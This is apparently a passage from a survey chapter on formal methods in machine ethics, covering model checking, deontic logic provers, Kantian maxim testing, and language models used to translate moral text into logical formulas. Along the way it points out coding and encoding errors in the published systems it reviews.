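Builders can check a BDI agent by *model checking*, in which a program explores every possible run of the agent within a model of its environment and tests whether some property always holds. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues used this method in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016) to show that their agent chooses the most ethical plan available, "to the best of its beliefs". The agent does something unethical only if it believes that every alternative is at least as bad.

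This is a strong result about the agent's choice. Model checking covers every sequence of events, including combinations of sensor reports that nobody thought to try, while a test flight would cover only one. It also provides the kind of guarantee Dyrkolbotn and colleagues asked for, that certain considerations always enter into the decision.

The proof assumes that the agent's beliefs are true, that the planner has listed every relevant plan and labelled each one correctly, and that the policy ranks the concerns properly. The early prototype used a stand-in planner, with the routes for each scenario written by hand. If a language model did the labelling instead, the proof would still be valid, but the aircraft's safety would depend on how accurately the model interpreted the situation on the runway. The labels also don't reflect probability, so a route with a tiny chance of hitting the manned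 aircraft gets the same label as one that is certain to hit it.

### Rankings written by hand

All of these agents depend on a person to order their attitudes, principles, values or concerns. Broersen concludes that the programmer is the "real moral source" in BOID. He also doubts that anyone could write a rule like "help your neighbour" for every situation, and suggests adding a component with general principles such as fairness and proportionality. He thinks that having an agent learn its rules from examples instead would lead to moral relativism.

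The usual reply is that people can read a written ranking and correct it. The brake-failure scenario tests this, because its published code numbers the four concerns in reverse. It gives damage to the aircraft itself a 4 and hitting a manned aircraft a 1. Under the paper's definition, in which higher numbers are graver, the agent would continue straight into the other aircraft. Model checking would not catch this error, because the policy would rank that route as the most ethical, but anyone who compares the four lines of code with the description can see it.

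The same paper contains a second, subtler discrepancy. Its general policy ranks damage to the aircraft as worse than damage to property, while its brake-failure policy ranks them the other way round. The aircraft turns left under either ranking. The rankings alone don't show which order the designers intended, so inspecting them helps only a reader who has some independent idea of what the order should be.

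Dennis and Fisher (2024) argue that eliciting values from stakeholders is not enough to guarantee that a system is correct, and they call for a more systematic account of the properties an ethical machine should have.

Experts can also disagree about which ethical theory a design implements. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of 48 ethical machines by Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), two philosophers and a computer scientist tried to identify the theory behind each machine. After several rounds of discussion, they still could not agree on four of the papers. When the survey team sent its classifications to the machines' developers, 12 of the 18 who replied proposed changes or additional citations, though mostly minor ones.

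The reply is therefore strongest for short lists whose entries do not interact, like the aircraft's four concerns, and weaker for BOID, where each conclusion can trigger or block other rules. Every rule in the conference example is sensible by itself, and a reader could approve all of them without noticing that the selfish agent will overspend and conclude that it has not.

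## Running moral logics on machines

A machine can't apply a written rule without a program that works out what follows from it. The builders in the previous section wrote a new program for each design. Doing this for modal logics would be slow, because there are many of them and few have their own prover (a program that searches for proofs). Researchers have therefore mostly translated moral formulas into languages that already have good tools.

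### Translating an operator

*Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) describes LogiKEy, a framework that translates deontic and other modal logics into higher-order logic. Higher-order logic can quantify over properties and functions as well as individual things, and it already has strong provers, such as Isabelle/HOL and Leo-III.

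The translation treats a statement as a function from worlds to truth values. For the care robot, *h* ("the robot helps") becomes the function that returns "true" for w3 and "false" for w2 and w4. A modal operator turns one such function into another. The diamond becomes:

◇ = λA. λw. ∃v (Rwv ∧ Av)

The symbol λ marks the inputs of a function. Given a statement A and a world w, this function returns "true" if A is true at some world v accessible from w, which is the truth clause from the first section. The obligation operator is a box, so it requires A at every accessible world:

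O = λA. λw. ∀v (Rwv → Av)

Once a designer has entered these definitions, the prover can unfold any formula that contains the operators. For example, Ross's inference from "the robot ought to help" to "the robot ought to help or recharge" becomes:

∀w (∀v (Rwv → hv) → ∀v (Rwv → (hv ∨ cv)))

No modal operator is left, and the proof is trivial. The software thus reproduces Ross's paradox along with the rest of standard deontic logic. A model finder instead looks for counterexamples. Given the claim that everything obligatory is also the case, it could return a model with two worlds, an actual one where the robot recharges and an acceptable one where it helps.

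LogiKEy projects have three layers: a logic, an ethical or legal theory written in it, and concrete cases. If a case gives the wrong result, the designer can change the theory or even the logic and run the case again. A finished system would take the actions that a planner suggests, the relevant facts and the theory, and return a verdict on each action with an explanation. The planner could be a neural network, since the system would judge each action before the robot takes it.

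Benzmüller and colleagues present two case studies. One deals with contrary-to-duty obligations in the European Union's data protection regulation. The larger one formalises the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent must accept that all agents have certain rights, or else contradict itself.

### Computational cost

Higher-order logic is undecidable, meaning that no program can determine for every formula whether it is a theorem. This common objection to the approach is less serious than it seems, because a formula translated from a decidable modal logic belongs to a decidable part of higher-order logic, and Isabelle passes such problems on to specialised solvers. Ross's inference, for example, is no harder after translation than before.

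More expressive logics cause problems. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (Lawniczak, 2025) used LogiKEy to encode parts of the Act. Standard deontic logic was enough for Article 5, which lists prohibited uses of AI, and Carmo and Jones's logic handled selected contrary-to-duty clauses, such as the duty to correct a system that breaks the rules. Isabelle's tools proved the correct sample judgements, found counterexamples to the incorrect ones and confirmed that the formulas were consistent.

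The Act also assigns duties to particular agents, such as providers and importers, so Lawniczak embedded a stit logic with time and obligation. The tools proved most of its axioms and refuted none, but the model finder could not find any models, presumably because the logic has only infinite ones. This is a serious limitation because a classical prover can derive anything from inconsistent rules, including permission to abandon a resident, and the designer here has no automatic way to confirm that the rules are consistent.

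People mostly use LogiKEy while designing systems, when a slow prover is tolerable. But a care robot that waits for a proof before helping a resident who has fallen delays that help. It therefore needs a rule for what to do when the prover doesn't finish in time, and choosing that rule is also a moral decision.

### Double effect in the deontic cognitive event calculus

Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu designed the deontic cognitive event calculus, a logic with operators for what agents know, believe, perceive, say, desire, intend and ought to do. It combines these operators with the event calculus, an older formalism for working out which facts an event makes true or false.

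In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017), they used it to state when an agent may perform an action that has both good and bad effects. Somewhat simplified, there are four conditions:

1. The action is not forbidden in itself.
2. Its good effects outweigh its bad ones by more than a set amount.
3. The agent intends some of the good effects and none of the bad ones.
4. No bad effect is a means to a good one.

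The system takes a formal description of the situation, including the agent's intentions and a utility for each effect, and tries to prove that the action meets the conditions. They ran the system on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill several people. Diverting the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person meets the conditions. Pushing someone in front of it to stop it does not, because the harm to that person is the means of saving the others. Tolmeijer and colleagues list the system among the few with published code.

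This follows the doctrine more faithfully than having a programmer label each option. However, the program takes the agent's intentions as input, so the third condition rules nothing out if designers write that a robot intends only the good effects. It would be safer to derive intentions from the robot's plan, for instance by counting an effect as intended if the plan would fail without it.

### Ethical principles as answer set programs

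In answer set programming, a programmer writes rules such as "conclude A if B holds and nothing shows that C". A solver returns the sets of conclusions that the rules support. New facts can remove old conclusions, which suits moral rules with exceptions. Robin Hood's judgements in the previous section came from such a program.

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, used the method to work out what an agent is responsible for, and tested it on the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect. In *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (2017), they divided the reasoning into four modules. The first simulates actions, the second traces their consequences, the third uses a theory of the good to evaluate those consequences, and the fourth uses a theory of the right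 to label each action permissible or impermissible. The designer supplies the actions, their effects and the weights of the values, and can replace one module without changing the others.

Their test case is a doctor who can give 100 patients one of three experimental treatments. The Gamma treatment cures 50 patients, but 30 of them survive only because they receive organs from the 30 patients it kills.

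| | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients cured | 15 | 30 | 50 |
| Patients killed | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Patients unchanged | 65 | 45 | 20 |
| *Is it permissible if the doctor must…* | | | |
| avoid the worst single consequence? | Yes | No | No |
| do more good than harm? | No | Yes | Yes |
| achieve the best total? | No | No | Yes |
| satisfy double effect? | No | Yes | No |
| never kill? | No | No | No |

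These verdicts assume that a cure counts for one point, a death for minus one and an unchanged patient for zero. Gamma then has the best total, at 20. Berreby and colleagues also ran a version that defines the good as respect for the right to life. In that version every patient who survives counts for one point, cured or not, so the totals become 60, 50 and 40, and the principle of the best total selects Alpha. The change of module works as intended, and it shows that one can predict little about what a machine will do from a label like "utilitarian".

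The program treats an action as permissible whenever it cannot derive that the action is impermissible. It therefore always gives an answer, but a coding mistake that blocks the derivation makes the program permit an action it should forbid. In the printed code, the last part of the double-effect test refers to a principle called "benefitsCosts", which the program elsewhere calls "benCosts". Nothing matches the wrong name, so the printed test would let the doctor give Alpha, which kills more patients than it cures. The published verdict on Alpha is correct, so the program that produced it presumably used the right name.

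### Two rankings in the IDP system

*A Model for Regulating of Ethical Preferences in Machine Ethics* (Baniasadi, Parent and colleagues) runs a stit logic called E-STIT in IDP, a system for reasoning about finite lists of objects and facts. The designer lists the worlds, each agent's choices, the formulas to evaluate and two rankings of the worlds, one utilitarian and one deontological. One ranking takes priority, and the other breaks ties. IDP returns the worlds in which each formula is true, including formulas about what an agent ought to bring about.

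In their main example, taken from earlier work by Bringsjord and colleagues, two robots are on night duty in an intensive care unit. Robot 1 could switch off the life support of a patient whose organs would save others, and robot 2 could withhold an expensive painkiller to save money.

| What happens | Utilitarian score | Deontological rank | Combined rank, deontology first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both robots care for their patients | 0 | 1 | 1 |
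| Only robot 2 withholds the painkiller | 1 | 2 (tied) | 2 |
| Only robot 1 switches off life support | 0.5 | 2 (tied) | 3 |
| Both happen | 1.5 | 4 | 4 |

Baniasadi and colleagues conclude that each robot ought to care for its patient. Their printed definition requires every outcome of the better choice to be at least as good as every outcome of the worse one. Robot 1 therefore has the obligation, since both outcomes in which it cares for its patient rank above both in which it does not. If robot 2 gives the painkiller while robot 1 switches off the life support, however, the result ranks third, and if robot 2 withholds the painkiller while robot 1 cares for its patient, the result ranks second. Neither of robot 2's choices is then better under the definition, so it has no obligation. Horty's original ought compares robot 2's choices separately for each thing robot 1 might do, and it gives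 the intended answer.

The paper reports runs of two other cases. In one, a fire alarm sounds just as a care robot should give an old woman her medicine, but there is no sign of fire. If deontology ranks first, the robot gives her the medicine before dealing with the alarm. In the other, a bus veers into an automated car's lane on a bridge. The car ought to drive off the bridge if utility ranks first, and to try to squeeze past the bus if deontology does. The designers wrote both rankings by hand, and the paper does not defend them.

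IDP avoids undecidability because its lists are finite. Checking formulas against a completely described situation takes polynomial time, and completing a partial description is in NP, so a solution is quick to check but may be slow to find. The description becomes the difficult part, because thirty independent yes-or-no facts produce more than a billion worlds, too many to rank by hand. A realistic system would therefore have to compute its rankings from values, as Lorini's logic of evaluation does.

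### Kant's universal law

In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, Olson (2026) tries to reduce the moral input to a single principle. Immanuel Kant held that people should act only on a maxim that they can at the same time will to become a universal law. A maxim combines an action and a purpose, as in "I will make a false promise in order to get money". Olson's logic has the following vocabulary.

| Formula | In words |
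|---|---|
| Does(a, b) | Agent a performs action b |
| Causes(A, B) | Doing or omitting the action in A brings about B |
| Wills(a, A) | Agent a wills that A be true |
| For(A, B) | A maxim: "I will do A in order to achieve B" |
| Perm, Imp, Obl | The maxim is permissible, impermissible or obligatory |

Because the last three apply to maxims, their verdicts depend on the agent's purpose. A surgeon may cut a willing patient to save her life, but the same cut would be wrong if it were made to get rid of a rival.

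To test a maxim, the program turns it into a law under which everyone with the maxim's purpose acts as the maxim describes. It then assumes that the agent wills both the law and the maxim, and looks for a contradiction. Usually the contradiction is that the action would no longer achieve its purpose if everyone did it. Olson works through three cases and writes out the proofs by hand.

| Maxim | Background facts | Contradiction |
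|---|---|---|
| Make a false promise to get travel money | Someone else wants travel money; a promise brings in money only if the other person believes it; people believe promises only if nobody makes false ones | The promise does and does not bring in the money |
| Murder a rival candidate to get a secure job | Someone else wants the job instead of the agent; murdering rivals secures a job only if nobody murders the agent | The murder does and does not secure the job |
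| Never help others, to have leisure | Everyone wants leisure; no rational agent can live without help from another | The agent wills to be alive and not to be alive |

The third case also needs a rule that only a living agent can will anything.

The approach is attractive because none of the background facts is a moral claim, but the verdicts depend heavily on those facts. The first case assumes that people believe promises only if nobody makes false ones. The agent's own lie is then enough to destroy all trust in promises, so the maxim defeats itself, and the proof reaches the right verdict without using Kant's idea of turning the maxim into a universal law. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional lies, and plans to add quantifiers such as "most" and "few".

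The care robot shows how background facts can also produce a bad verdict. Suppose its maxim is never to help anyone, in order to keep its battery charged. Under the universal law, every agent that wants a charged battery stops helping. Human technicians don't have this goal, so they keep maintaining the robot, and the contradiction from the third case does not arise. Unless the designers add another fact that produces a contradiction, the robot is permitted to leave any resident who falls on the floor without help.

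### Logical omniscience

Olson's proofs use the rule that an agent who wills something also wills whatever follows from it. By this rule, a patient who wills to have a tooth filled also wills the pain, if fillings always hurt that patient. Olson argues that an agent who is committed to something and knows what it entails must be committed to that too. But the rule applies even when the agent does not know what follows, so it is another form of logical omniscience.

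This idealisation is defensible in a test of what a perfectly rational agent could will, but it does more harm when a machine judges people. For example, software might have to decide whether a nurse knowingly gave a resident two incompatible medicines. If a box operator represents the nurse's knowledge, the logic implies that the nurse knows everything that follows from the labels, including an interaction that would take a pharmacist an hour to work out. The software could then prove that the nurse acted knowingly.

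A designer can avoid this by storing a person's explicit beliefs as a list of formulas and treating their consequences as implicit, as Lorini does in work on belief bases. The judgement about the nurse should use only the list. The problem is smaller for the robot's own choices, because a remote consequence that the robot provably "knows" doesn't affect its behaviour until the program derives it.

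To permit a maxim under Olson's test, a program has to establish that no contradiction follows, and in a logic with full quantifiers no program can always do this. A search will eventually find a contradiction if there is one, but it may run forever if there is none. Olson classes a maxim as impermissible unless a proof shows that it is permissible, which is the opposite of the default in the doctor's program. This default guards against false promises, but it would also stop a robot from helping a resident until the search had finished. The maxim of waiting would need permission too, so forbidding whatever remains unproved leaves the robot with no safe option.

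### Language models and moral formulas

Most of these systems need a person to describe each situation in formulas. Language models could take over that work, and they can also be tested for logical consistency. *Incoherent by Design* tested whether models contradict themselves within a single moral theory. It used four scenarios, such as lying to a dying mother with dementia about her husband's death. For each scenario, the team wrote nine prompts, three each in the spirit of deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Three small open models, from the GPT, Llama and Mistral families, answered all 36 prompts.

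Agents based on Google's Gemini models and human annotators translated the 108 answers into modal formulas. The team compared, in pairs, the three answers that each model gave to the same scenario under the same theory. It counted a conflict in 9 of 36 pairs for deontology, 7 of 36 for utilitarianism and 3 of 36 for virtue ethics. The paper's overall averages for the last two are higher than its detailed results imply. The abstract's figure of "up to 78%" comes from the lie to the mother under deontology, where 7 of 9 pairs conflicted.

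Some of these conflicts are doubtful. In the paper's first worked example, one answer holds that the choice is correct if and only if it rests on motives and consequences. The other holds that it is correct if and only if one ought to weigh honesty against harm. Both formulas can be true together, so a prover would have found no contradiction. The prompts also differ, since one describes telling the lie and the other telling the truth. The method is promising, but an automatic consistency check should replace the judgement that two formulas "do not completely align". The paper also tested only small models, the largest with 20 billion parameters, so its results are little evidence about the leading ones.

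Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, studied a problem that would affect any model that translates text into deontic logic. They had models classify 445 everyday sentences that express no obligation as "deontic" or not. GPT-4o classified 2% of them as deontic. When the researchers added words such as "must" or "ought to", this rose to 98%, and negated forms such as "must not" had the same effect. People's ratings of obligation also rose, but less than GPT-4o's (from 1.9 to 3.3 on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 0.1 to 4.9).

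The models may partly have been answering a question about wording, since "must" is a deontic word. When the researchers asked instead whether a sentence demanded compliance in all cases, GPT-4o said yes for almost none of the everyday sentences, with or without the added words, but those words still affected other models' answers. Four labelled examples and an instruction to reason reduced the average rate across six models from 88% to 28%. In 110 further cases, where someone could not fulfil an obligation, the added words did not consistently change the models' answers about whether it still applied.

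A translator with this bias might turn "a picnic list should include sandwiches" into an obligation, which a prover would then enforce. Park and colleagues found the picnic sentence in a dataset used to train models, which suggests that the bias comes from training data.

Xin Quan, Marco Valentino, Louise Dennis and André Freitas combined language models with symbolic checkers. In their 2024 system Logic-Explainer, a model explains step by step why an act is wrong, a solver tests whether the verdict follows, and the model revises the explanation if it does not. In a related system not specific to ethics, the model writes formulas for Isabelle to check. These checks catch invalid steps but can miss false premises and mistranslated sentences.

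### Choosing the right formula

The size of the task is no longer a good reason to doubt that people can formalise ethics. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, October 2026) reports that dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, took 24 days to produce a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof of about 15,000 pages. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports that dozens of agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. A similar effort could probably turn an entire code of medical ethics into formulas.

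The harder question is whether those formulas would express what the code means. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, and mathematicians agree on what the line means. Once they have checked that line and its definitions, they can leave the rest to the machine. With a moral rule, the statement itself is what people disagree about or get wrong, and several examples from these systems show how easily this happens:

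- In encoding the AI Act, Lawniczak wrote that if a system complies with the rules, its provider "must not" take corrective action. The paper concedes that "need not" may be better. Under the first reading, a provider that makes a compliant system safer could be breaking the law.
- Berreby and colleagues express Kant's ban on using people merely as means by forbidding any action that involves people in a way the agent did not aim at. In their medical program, a treatment that cured 99 patients and left one unchanged would be impermissible, since the doctor did not aim to leave anyone unchanged.
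- From the case of never helping others, Olson derives a duty that the paper reads as "Karli must help someone". The formula states that she must help someone in order to have leisure, which is hardly the motive Kant had in mind.

The descriptions in a formula matter as much as its operators. If "Karli murders Jan" becomes "Karli destroys a collection of cells", the maxim may pass Olson's test. Olson accepts that choosing the right description probably still takes moral judgement, so the logic reduces the need for human intuition but does not remove it.

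Provers can help with this problem but cannot solve it. For each moral formula, designers could list some verdicts that should follow and some that should not, and have the prover and the model finder check them. A single test with a harmless treatment would have exposed the fault in the second example. LogiKEy suits this work because designers can revise the theory or the logic whenever a verdict looks wrong. People who did not write the formulas should draw up the list, since authors tend to test the cases they already had in mind.

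### Constructed cases

Researchers have tested hardly any of this work on cases they did not invent or borrow from philosophy. In the 2020 survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues, more than half of the systems had no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a worked example. About half of the rest had formal proofs, which show only that a system follows its specification. The field had no benchmarks, and about three in four systems needed someone to prepare the input by hand.

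The newer systems have done little to change this. For instance, Lerma and Peñaloza (2025), in *NAEL*, propose combining deontic logic with a theory of learning under uncertainty, and illustrate the proposal with an agent that divides water among two communities and a wildlife sanctuary during a drought. They describe how the agent would compare two allocations but give no numbers from a run.

The encodings of the AI Act and the data protection regulation come closest to real use, because legislators did not write those texts to test a logic. But the researchers supplied the sample judgements about the AI Act themselves. A stronger test for the care robot would use a care home's incident records. The designers would fix their formulas first, the robot's own software would translate each record into logical form, and experienced carers would judge the verdicts without knowing which came from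 the machine.
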